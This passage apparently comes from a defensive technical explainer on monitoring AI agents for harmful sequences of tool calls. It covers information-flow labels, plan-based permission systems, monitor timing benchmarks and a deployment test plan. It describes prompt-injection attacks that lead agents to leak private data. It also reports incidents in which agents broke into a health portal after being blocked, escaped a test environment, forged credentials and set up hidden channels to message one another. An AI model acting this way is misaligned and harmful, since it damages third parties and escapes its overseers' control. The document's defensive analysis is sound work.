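The GitHub leak would run through it like this:

| Action | State before | Decision | State after |
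|---|---|---|---|
| Read the public issue | Open | Allow | Open |
| Read the private files | Open | Allow | Restricted |
| Open the public pull request | Restricted | Block | Restricted |

If Maria had dictated the same text herself, the agent would not have read a private file, and the automaton would have allowed the pull request. The automaton can therefore allow a call in one sequence and block an identical call in another, which a check on each call alone can't do.

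But the automaton records only that the agent read something private, not what it did with the information. If Maria asks for a summary of her private notes and then, in the same session, for a spelling correction on a public page, the rule blocks the correction.

### What a rule guarantees

The two-state rule gives a guarantee under three conditions:

- Every action that reads private data or posts in public passes through the software that enforces the rule.
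- That software classifies these actions correctly.
- The agent can't change the rule or the stored state.

If all three hold, no session can contain a public post after a private read, even if the attack is new and has fooled the model.

A statistical monitor can't provide this for any session. Its recall is an average over the attacks in a test, and a real attacker can try again. If a monitor misses 7% of attempts at random, an attacker who makes ten attempts has about a 52% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.93¹⁰).

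The guarantee covers only the forbidden combination, though. Schneider also showed that a monitor that can only watch a program and stop it can enforce a rule that a session breaks at a definite moment, such as "never delete this file", but not one such as "restore the file eventually", because the agent might still restore it later.

Such a monitor also cannot guarantee complete secrecy. Suppose an agent reads a private budget and then sends a public greeting only if the budget has grown. The greeting contains no private text, but someone who knows about the condition can infer from it that the budget has grown. To detect this leak, the monitor would need to know what the agent would have done with a different budget.

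### Labels for secrecy and trust

A rule that follows the data can be more precise than one that blocks every public post after a private read. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that attaches two labels to data. The secrecy label lists who may read the data, and the trust label records whether an outsider could have influenced it.

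When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. If Maria and Tom may read one file, and Maria and Ana may read another, only Maria may read a summary of both. If either source is untrusted, the summary is untrusted too.

FIDES can then enforce two rules before a tool call:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action only if it chose the action and its arguments using trusted data.
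- **Permitted flow:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

In the GitHub leak, the stranger's issue makes the conversation untrusted, and the private files limit its readers to Maria. The pull request breaks both rules, because a stranger may have influenced the decision to open it and anyone could read it.

Maria may sometimes want to publish an extract from a private file. If she asks the agent to post it, the call satisfies the trusted-action rule but breaks the permitted-flow rule. An administrator can allow this by requiring calls to satisfy only one of the two rules. This would still block the leak, which breaks both.

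These rules work only if the labels follow the data from a tool's response into the arguments of later calls. Software can trace a value from one variable to the next in a conventional program, but an agent's data passes through a language model, which may copy a sentence, paraphrase it or make a different decision because of it. The host therefore can't reliably determine which parts of the context affected an argument.

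A cautious system gives everything the model writes the strictest labels found anywhere in its context. This is safe if the original labels are right, but a single untrusted web page then makes all the agent's later decisions untrusted. Some researchers try to identify the messages that influenced a response and generate it again from those alone. This can justify looser labels but requires more computation.

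### Hiding untrusted data from the planner

FIDES avoids much of this problem by keeping untrusted data out of the context of the model that plans the work. It stores the data in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name. Suppose a user wants the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and FIDES stores their untrusted text in a variable.
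2. A separate language model, which has no tools, reads the text and answers only "yes" or "no" to whether there is a request.
3. If the answer is yes, the separate model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
4. The planning model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An injected instruction in an email could still produce a false "yes" or a wrong date. But it can't give the planning model a new instruction, because that model receives only one yes-or-no answer from the emails. Simon Willison, who coined the term "lethal trifecta", proposed the basic two-model pattern in 2023.

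Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections. They compared it with a basic agent that labels its whole context and a stricter agent that can pass variables between tools but never read their contents. These results are for GPT-4o. Completion rates are simple averages over the four environments, measured without attacks, and attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly.

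| Agent | Tasks completed, rules off | Tasks completed, rules on | Successful attacks, rules off | Successful attacks, rules on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels the whole context | 84% | 42% | 152 | 0 |
| Passes variables without reading them | 47% | 46% | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 61% | 50% | 21 | 0 |

Labelling the whole context halved the number of completed tasks. Hiding untrusted data restored some of them, but FIDES still completed far fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Some failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are old, so current ones may well handle the variables better.

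Other failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the trusted-action rule forbids when the file is untrusted. Even a better model can't complete such a task without an exception to the rule.

The perfect security result also depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company can't know which fields future attacks will use, and one wrongly trusted field could let an injection through. Even with perfect labels, FIDES prevents only direct flows of data, so the agent's choice of actions can still leak information, as in the budget example.

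### Is the lost work a fair measure of the cost?

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that comparisons like this make flow rules look worse than they are, because people rarely let an unprotected agent act without supervision. GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, for instance, asks the user to approve any tool call that isn't read-only. An agent with flow rules needs to ask only about calls that the rules can't clear.

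They therefore count the approvals an agent needs as well as the tasks it completes. On AgentDojo, basic labelling reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing task completion. Their own agent, Prudentia, gives the model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. When no approvals were available, it completed up to 9% more tasks.

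Prudentia also lets the user make exceptions. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items that each require a consequential action, the user can endorse the email once, which changes its label to trusted, instead of approving ten separate calls. Each decision then matters more, because if the user overlooks an injected instruction in the email, the trusted-action rule no longer protects against it.

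Kolluri and colleagues chose not to let users relax secrecy labels in the same way. Whether sharing private information is acceptable depends on the recipient and the situation, so the user has to approve each call that would share it.

These measurements come from harmless tasks and assume that users approve every necessary call. They show how many questions an agent would ask, but not how often a tired user would give the wrong answer.

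### Three systems that start from the user's request

CaMeL, Progent and AuthGraph work out from the user's request what the agent should be allowed to do, then hold the agent to it.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), is the strictest approach. One model plans the tool calls and how data moves between them before any untrusted text arrives, and a separate model without tools processes that text. An injection can therefore corrupt a value but can't add a step to the plan. If a user asks for a summary of the open issues on GitHub, the plan doesn't need to include private files. However, CaMeL can't choose new steps based on what it reads, so it would struggle with a request to follow whatever instructions the issues contain.

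*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system, in which a language model writes a list of permitted tools and arguments and revises it as the agent learns more. For example, once the agent has found the user's name on the messaging service Slack, Progent can restrict messages to that recipient. A solver, a program that checks logical statements, compares each new list with the old one. Progent automatically accepts changes that only remove permissions, but any change that adds one needs approval.

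Progent guarantees that an agent's permissions can't grow without approval. That guarantee wasn't useful in its main test, because the software approved every request for more permissions. The attack success rate on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. The initial list alone reduced it to 2.5%, and human review reduced it to zero. Only 6% of the changes needed approval.

Progent also works with MCP. Shi and colleagues converted AgentDojo's tools into MCP servers and connected them to several agent frameworks. With Progent in place, about 1% of attacks succeeded. However, Progent doesn't track where an argument's text came from. If Maria asks the agent to fix a public bug using her private notes, Progent has to let it read the notes and open a pull request. A rule that allows any text in the pull request would also let the agent include her salary from the notes.

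AuthGraph does track where arguments come from. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A malicious hotel listing contains an instruction to use a particular flight code. AuthGraph has already determined, from the user's request alone, that the code must come from the flight search. It detects the attack because the code isn't in the flight results.

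This check relies partly on a language model, though. An exact text match can confirm that a value came from a permitted source, but if there is no match, a language model decides. A language model also judges text that the agent composes from what it has read. Another language-model check decides whether an unexpected tool call fits the task, and without it, AuthGraph's attack success rate rose from 1% to 21%. For open-ended requests, such as replying to urgent emails, AuthGraph also reads the untrusted emails before extending its plan, though it can add only tools it listed in advance. Its guarantee is therefore weaker than that of a fixed rule.

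Wang and colleagues tested all three systems with GPT-4o on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The completion rates are for sessions without attacks:

| Defence | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 79% | 39% | 53% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
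| Progent | 2% | 76% | 2% | 7% |
| AuthGraph | 1% | 76% | 2% | 51% |

AuthGraph's result on AgentDyn is impressive, but Wang and colleagues were testing their own system against rivals. They suggest that CaMeL completed none of the tasks because its strict data-flow rules can't accommodate open-ended work. That is plausible, but a problem with the set-up could also explain the result. They also put FIDES's completion rate at about 25%, half the average in Costa and colleagues' own results.

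The protection also costs time. CaMeL took about nine times as long per task as an unprotected agent, and AuthGraph nearly twice as long.

### Actions that bypass the tool calls

Rules on tool calls can't control everything a tool does after it starts. An agent might write a forbidden command into a script and later run the script with a harmless-looking call. A tampered MCP server, like those King and colleagues tested, can also read files that no tool call mentions.

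*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) moves enforcement into the operating system. It labels processes, files and network connections, and passes the labels on when one affects another. A process that reads a file of secret keys gets that file's label, and a rule can then stop the process from connecting to an outside address. The same rule applies whether the agent used a built-in tool, a script or a local MCP server. With 32 rules active, ActPlane slowed a set of typical agent actions by 1.9%.

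ActPlane can also enforce the order of actions. One of its rules lets an agent save a code change to the project's history only if the tests have passed since the last edit. The rule is another small automaton, since passing the tests unlocks the action and a new edit locks it again.

In a test with 38 rules and 190 recorded pieces of coding work, ActPlane corrected 86 of 114 violations. Three systems that check tool calls, including a version of FIDES, each corrected 38 to 44. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts and other files, which ActPlane was designed to handle. ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 pieces of work that followed the rules, compared with 24 to 28 for each of the other systems.

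Like endpoint software, ActPlane can't tell the private read from the public post if both go through GitHub's remote server, but a tool-call rule in the host or a gateway could. An administrator who wants to cover both routes needs rules at both levels.

If a rule strictly banned network connections after an agent read a private local file, the agent couldn't reach a model in the cloud, so the administrator has to make an exception for the model provider. Labels also accumulate over a long session until the agent can do very little. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting a fresh process, which clears the labels. But if the host gives that process the old conversation, it receives the private text without its label.

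### Who writes the rules?

A security team can write a few general rules, such as a ban on publishing customer data, but more specific rules require knowledge of the project. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects and found 1,361 rules. Only 16% depended on earlier actions or the movement of data, and 95% of those also required knowledge of the project or the current task. For example, a tool can't enforce "Run the tests before saving" until someone specifies the command that runs the tests.

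Language models can do much of this work cheaply. In the same study, a model translated 607 rules into ActPlane's language for less than three cents each, and every translation compiled after at most one retry. But a rule can compile and still be wrong. In the test with 190 pieces of work, overly broad rules caused 17 of ActPlane's 18 wrongful interventions, while overly narrow ones missed violations. The model revised its rules after receiving evidence of the 28 failures, and ActPlane then handled 26 of them correctly. Because this retest used the same cases, it doesn't show how well the revised rules would handle new ones.

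*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly criticizes Progent because its guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and malicious text in a tool's response could lead the system to loosen those rules. Progent's solver makes such a change visible, but someone still has to refuse it.

ActPlane loads the most important rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't weaken them later. The agent can add rules, but only to restrict itself further. If an injection takes control of the agent, the rules it added may be useless, but the original ones still apply.

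### A different rule for the document example

None of these data-flow rules would protect the patent application. The document never leaves the user's storage, so the permitted-flow rule has nothing to block. The three requests come from the user's own account, so the trusted-action rule allows the deletions. CaMeL, Progent and AuthGraph all assume that the user's request is legitimate and would base their plans or permissions on it. If the deletions had come from instructions in a stranger's text, the trusted-action rule could have stopped them, but it doesn't help against a stolen account or an honest mistake.

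The closest rule in the ActPlane paper comes from a real project and forbids an agent from deleting anything in a certain data folder. It would protect the patent application if the application were in that folder, but it would also prevent the agent from helping the user clear out the folder.

A more precise rule would require at least one copy of the document to remain in storage. Enforcing it would mean keeping a count of the copies and blocking any action that would reduce the count to zero.

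| Harmful order | Copies left | Decision | Harmless order | Copies left | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress the document | 2 | Allow | Delete all ZIP archives | 1 | Allow |
| Delete the original | 1 | Allow | Compress the document | 2 | Allow |
| Delete all ZIP archives | 0 | Block | Delete the original | 1 | Allow |

The rule allows the useful clean-up and blocks the destructive one, although both contain the same three calls.

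Costa and colleagues say their system could be extended to check rules over the whole history of actions, which could include this one. But a session's history may not be enough. If the agent compressed the document yesterday and deletes the archives today, the software has to check what is in storage. It must also look inside archives, since a ZIP file's bytes differ from those of the document it holds. ActPlane doesn't examine file contents, so in its current form it couldn't enforce the rule.

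The software also has to consider the effect of a whole call. If the original is gone and two archives each contain a copy, deleting one archive is safe, but deleting both destroys the last copies. If two agents each delete one archive at the same time, both checks could find two copies and allow the deletion. The storage system therefore has to process such deletions one at a time.

The rule also can't apply to every file, because most files exist only once and almost nothing could be deleted. Someone has to decide which documents need protection and who may lift it. If the user's account alone can lift it, so can an attacker who has stolen that account.

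## Can a harmful sequence be stopped before it does damage?

A defender can stop a harmful sequence by intervening before the first call that nobody can undo. The last-copy rule does this by checking each deletion before the agent carries it out. Many session monitors, including Zavrak's classifier and the ACE detectors, score a session only after it ends, when the salary is already public or the document is gone.

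### The last useful moment

The evidence grows with each step of the two examples, while the chance to reverse the damage disappears at the third:

| Example | Step | What the host can establish | Can anyone undo the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub leak | Read the public issue | A stranger's text is in the conversation | Yes, by starting again without the issue |
| GitHub leak | Read the private files | The conversation also contains private data that the user didn't ask about | Largely, by discarding the session, as no stranger has the data yet |
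| GitHub leak | Open the public pull request | Before the call, the exact text that the agent wants to publish | No, because people may have copied the text |
| Document | Compress the document | There are two copies | Yes, by deleting the archive |
| Document | Delete the original | The archive holds the only copy | Yes, by unpacking the archive |
| Document | Delete all ZIP archives | Before the call, that it would destroy the last copy | Only from a backup |

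In both examples, the last chance to prevent the damage is just before the third call. Intervening earlier means acting on less evidence. After the first step of the document example, for instance, the agent has only made a spare copy of a file.

There may be very little time to stop a harmful sequence. In the invented log of Maria's leak, the agent opened the pull request five seconds after it read the salary file. No security team can respond to an alert that quickly, so either software has to decide whether to block the call, or the host has to hold the call until a person decides.

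An administrator can also give a monitor more time to prevent lasting damage. If the storage system keeps deleted files for 30 days, the third step of the document example can be undone, and a monitor that takes a day to find the problem is fast enough. A host could similarly hold public posts for ten minutes before sending them, which would give a slower monitor time to read the session but would also delay every harmless post.

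### StepShield: measuring when the alarm comes

Recall doesn't measure whether an alarm came in time. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests when monitors flag an attack as well as whether they do.

They collected 127 patterns of harmful behaviour from their own work with coding agents, databases of known attacks and reports of AI incidents. Language models then wrote pairs of sessions, each 3 to 20 steps long. Both sessions in a pair have the same task, but in one the agent departs from it at a marked step, for example by sending credentials to an outside address. The monitor receives one step at a time and judges it before the agent carries it out.

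The main measure is the early intervention rate. If *r* is the first harmful step, then:

```text
                            attacks first flagged from step r to step r + k
early intervention rate  =  -----------------------------------------------

all attacks flagged
```

The researchers normally set *k* to 3. If the agent first does something harmful at step 8, an alarm at steps 8 to 11 counts as early. An alarm at step 12 is late, and an alarm at step 5 does not count because the agent had not yet done anything harmful. The rate excludes attacks that the monitor misses, so multiplying it by recall gives the share of all attacks caught early.

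The main test used 108 attacks and 108 harmless sessions, based on patterns that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors:

| Monitor | Attacks flagged | Early intervention rate | Share of all attacks caught early | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 20% | 77.8% |
| 23 categories of behavioural rules | 24.1% | 8% | 2% | 25.0% |
| Text patterns, with GPT-4.1-mini for unclear steps | 75.9% | 40% | 30% | 44.4% |
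| GPT-4.1-mini for every step | 95.4% | 89% | 85% | 5.6% |
| o4-mini for every step | 88% | 97% | 85% | 0.9% |

The text patterns flagged most attacks, but on average their first alarm came five steps before anything harmful happened. Their timing was no better than raising an alarm at a random step. The language models were much better at identifying the harmful step.

These results are less reassuring for the GitHub leak, because an alarm three steps after the pull request would count as early even though the data would already be public. On a larger set of 1,278 sessions, GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate was 59% with the three-step window and 34% with a one-step window, which still counts alarms that came one step too late.

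The false positive rate also changed greatly between the two sets. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 5.6% of harmless sessions in the main test and 36.4% in the larger set, while the text patterns went from 77.8% to 18.6%. Felicia and colleagues explain that the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the text patterns, which made its harmless sessions unusually easy for the patterns and unusually hard for the language model. This is convincing for the text patterns, but it is less clear why those templates would be harder for a language model, so 5.6% is an uncertain estimate.

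Most of StepShield's attacks contain a step that looks wrong by itself, such as creating a backdoor account, so it isn't mainly a test of harmful sequences made of valid steps either. On the larger set, GPT-4.1-mini's early intervention rate was 52% when it received only the current step and 59% when it also received the previous five steps.

Longer sessions were harder, with the rate falling from 71% for sessions of 3 to 8 steps to 47% for sessions of 15 to 20 steps. Real coding sessions can be far longer.

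### What a live monitor has to remember

To judge a call before it happens, a monitor needs a record of earlier calls. ChainWatch would keep only the last ten. Narayan and colleagues chose that number because the attacks they studied spanned four to seven calls.

This is enough for the GitHub leak, but not for every long task. Suppose Maria's agent reads her salary file, spends 40 calls fixing a bug and then opens a pull request. The file read is no longer among the last ten calls, so the monitor's record is the same as if the agent had never opened the file.

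A lasting record solves this problem. The two-state rule on public posts keeps one, but it would block even a harmless post 40 calls later. If the monitor also stores which file the agent read, it can compare that file's text with the proposed post and interrupt less often.

Giving a language model the whole history may not be the answer either. In StepShield, the early intervention rate on the larger set fell from 59% to 55% when GPT-4.1-mini received all earlier steps instead of the last five. The difference is small and the sessions were short, but it suggests that a monitor needs the right facts more than it needs every fact. For the two examples, a monitor could combine the most recent calls with a short list that lasts for the whole session:

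- what the user asked for, and any exceptions the user has approved;
- whether a stranger's text has entered the conversation, and from where;
- which private data the agent has read;
- how many copies remain of each protected document.

The monitor should keep this list outside the agent's conversation. A host may summarise a long conversation to save space, and the summary could leave out the private file. If the agent writes the list itself, an injected instruction could also influence what it writes.

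### Across sessions and between agents

A record that ends with the session can't connect an injected instruction to harm it causes the next day. If an agent saves a note after reading a stranger's text, the host can store an "untrusted" label with the note and restore the label whenever a later session reads it. Without the label, the note would appear to be the user's own.

The same applies when one agent gives work to another. Suppose one agent reads the salary file and passes a summary to a second agent, which opens the pull request. Nothing in the second agent's record marks the summary as private unless the host passes the label along with it.

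People who approve the calls can have the same problem. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) warns that each agent's approval screen may show only its own tools, so nobody sees the complete chain. It adds that a task shared by five agents can produce five approval requests in a row, which makes approval fatigue worse. The paper is a list of threats drafted with the help of generative AI, and it does not measure how often this happens.

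Labels also fail if agents communicate through an unplanned channel. In one of the incidents below, OpenAI's agents left notes for one another in a service meant for downloading software packages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI agents also exchanged messages on an outside wiki. A monitor that follows only official handovers would miss both, so defenders need to treat any storage that several agents can write to as a possible channel.

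### Choosing a response

A monitor's alarm doesn't prevent anything by itself. The result depends on what happens next:

| Response | Delay before it takes effect | Harm it can prevent | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the call | None | None in this session | Some storage |
| Alert a security team | Minutes to hours | Later steps of a long attack | An analyst's time |
| Ask the user | None, as the call waits for an answer | The proposed call, if the user notices the problem and isn't the attacker | An interruption, and less attention to the next request |
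| Pause the session | None | All further calls in the session, until someone reviews it | A delayed task |
| Block the call | None | The proposed call, though the agent may try another route | A failed step, and perhaps a failed task |
| Revoke the token | None if the server checks the token's status at each call, otherwise until the token expires | Further calls with that token in any session | Every task that uses the token stops |

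Only asking, pausing or blocking could reliably stop the GitHub leak at its third step. Revoking the token would work too if it took effect immediately, but it would interrupt Maria's other conversations. In the document example, the local file server may not have a token to revoke.

The response can become stricter as the evidence grows. For example, ChainWatch moves from issuing warnings to blocking calls. However, a warning doesn't pause the pending call, so an analyst may open the warning after the agent has finished.

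OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes a response plan for much longer attacks. OpenAI aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For severe alerts, the staff on call should pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing by default is sensible because staff don't have to prove that an attack is happening before they act. But this process could take an hour, which is fast enough to help against an intrusion that lasts for days but too slow to stop a leak that takes five seconds.

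OpenAI's coding agent Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode, in which a second model reviews individual calls that need elevated permissions and either blocks risky ones or asks the user about them. When OpenAI ran this second model on records from the Hugging Face incident, the model flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. OpenAI calls these experiments preliminary and gives no false positive rate. The mode might not review any of the calls in the GitHub leak if the agent already had permission to make them.

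### Two incidents in 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI's agents show how long detection can take outside a benchmark. In both, the agents were running in OpenAI's internal research systems without the usual safeguards of its public products. Neither appears to have involved MCP, and both included invalid steps.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | 11–13 July |
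| OpenAI discovers its agents' role | 11 August | 20 July |
| Delay from the first access | 54 days | 9 days |
| Records that revealed it | OpenAI's records of its models' past runs | Alerts in OpenAI's own systems, and credentials that both companies had found |
| Steps that were not valid | Using a flaw to make the server carry out instructions | Exploiting flaws, using other people's credentials and forging administrator tokens |

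In the first incident, an agent researching spending on medicine used a public statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent began with routine requests and broke in after the portal blocked its access to certain information. The agent read non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records.

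A review of billions of past training and evaluation runs uncovered the incident. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August, and documents released by the Australian parliament show that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, Australian time. OpenAI waited until 10 September to email the agency responsible. The agency's security team first saw the email almost 36 hours after it arrived, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

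A session monitor could have connected the refusal with what the agent did next. But stopping this attack didn't require one, since a secure server would have rejected the harmful request regardless of what came before. OpenAI has since told the Australian parliament that it monitors its models in real time during tests and raises an alarm if they use the internet unexpectedly. According to Infobae's report on the hearing, OpenAI said this allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours.

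The attack on Hugging Face began during tests of OpenAI models' hacking ability, when the agents escaped their test environment and looked for the test answers in Hugging Face's systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself, but did not know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. So even a detailed record on the target's side did not identify the agents' operator.

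OpenAI made the connection to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. On 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems that was not part of the attack. While investigating that activity, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July, Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack.

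On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders traced the activity to one of the hacking tests, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service, so they took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings.

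The nine-day delay was partly due to people underestimating an alarm that a tool had raised in June. OpenAI now says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight. Fortune reports that the outside review by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, covered only about a week, on terms that OpenAI set.

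One part of the Hugging Face incident resembles a harmful sequence of valid actions. The agents first built their message board with credentials OpenAI had given them, without exploiting a flaw. Each agent was allowed to use the package service, but together they created a channel that nobody had intended. The later break-ins involved openly unauthorised steps, so these incidents are better evidence about slow responses than about whether a monitor can recognise a chain of harmless-looking calls.

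### A test plan for a deployment

A company can't rely on published scores to predict how a monitor will perform with its own agents and tools. It can run its own test in an isolated copy of its systems, with invented private data:

1. **Build chains of harmless-looking steps.** Include leaks, destroyed data and accidents, and check that the existing per-call checks allow every step. Some chains should cover long sessions, several sessions or several agents.
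2. **Match each chain with ordinary work.** The best match contains the same calls in a harmless order, or the same final call with data from a permitted source.
3. **Keep some tasks unseen.** Whoever adjusts the monitor should not have access to the tasks and kinds of attack in the final test. Otherwise, the monitor may only recognise familiar work, as happened with Zavrak's metadata detector.
4. **Give a second monitor only the final call.** If it does just as well, the test contains too many calls that look harmful by themselves and says little about sequences.
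5. **Measure alarms per day.** Run the monitor on at least two weeks of real work without letting it block anything. If the security team can check 20 alarms a day, set the monitor to produce no more than that, and use the same setting for every other measurement.
6. **Time the whole response.** Record when the monitor raises the alarm, when someone decides what to do and when the agent actually stops. Include nights and weekends, and don't tell the staff on call which alarms are tests.
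7. **Count the chains stopped before the irreversible call.** Report alarms that come later separately, because they help only with the investigation. Count harmless tasks that fail because of the monitor as well.

The number of chains tested limits how precise the result is. If the monitor stops 45 of 50 chains in time, the measured rate is 90%, but the true rate for similar chains could plausibly be from 79% to 96%. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the agent's model, adds a tool or changes a permission, since any of these can create a new sequence or change the data the monitor receives from an old one.
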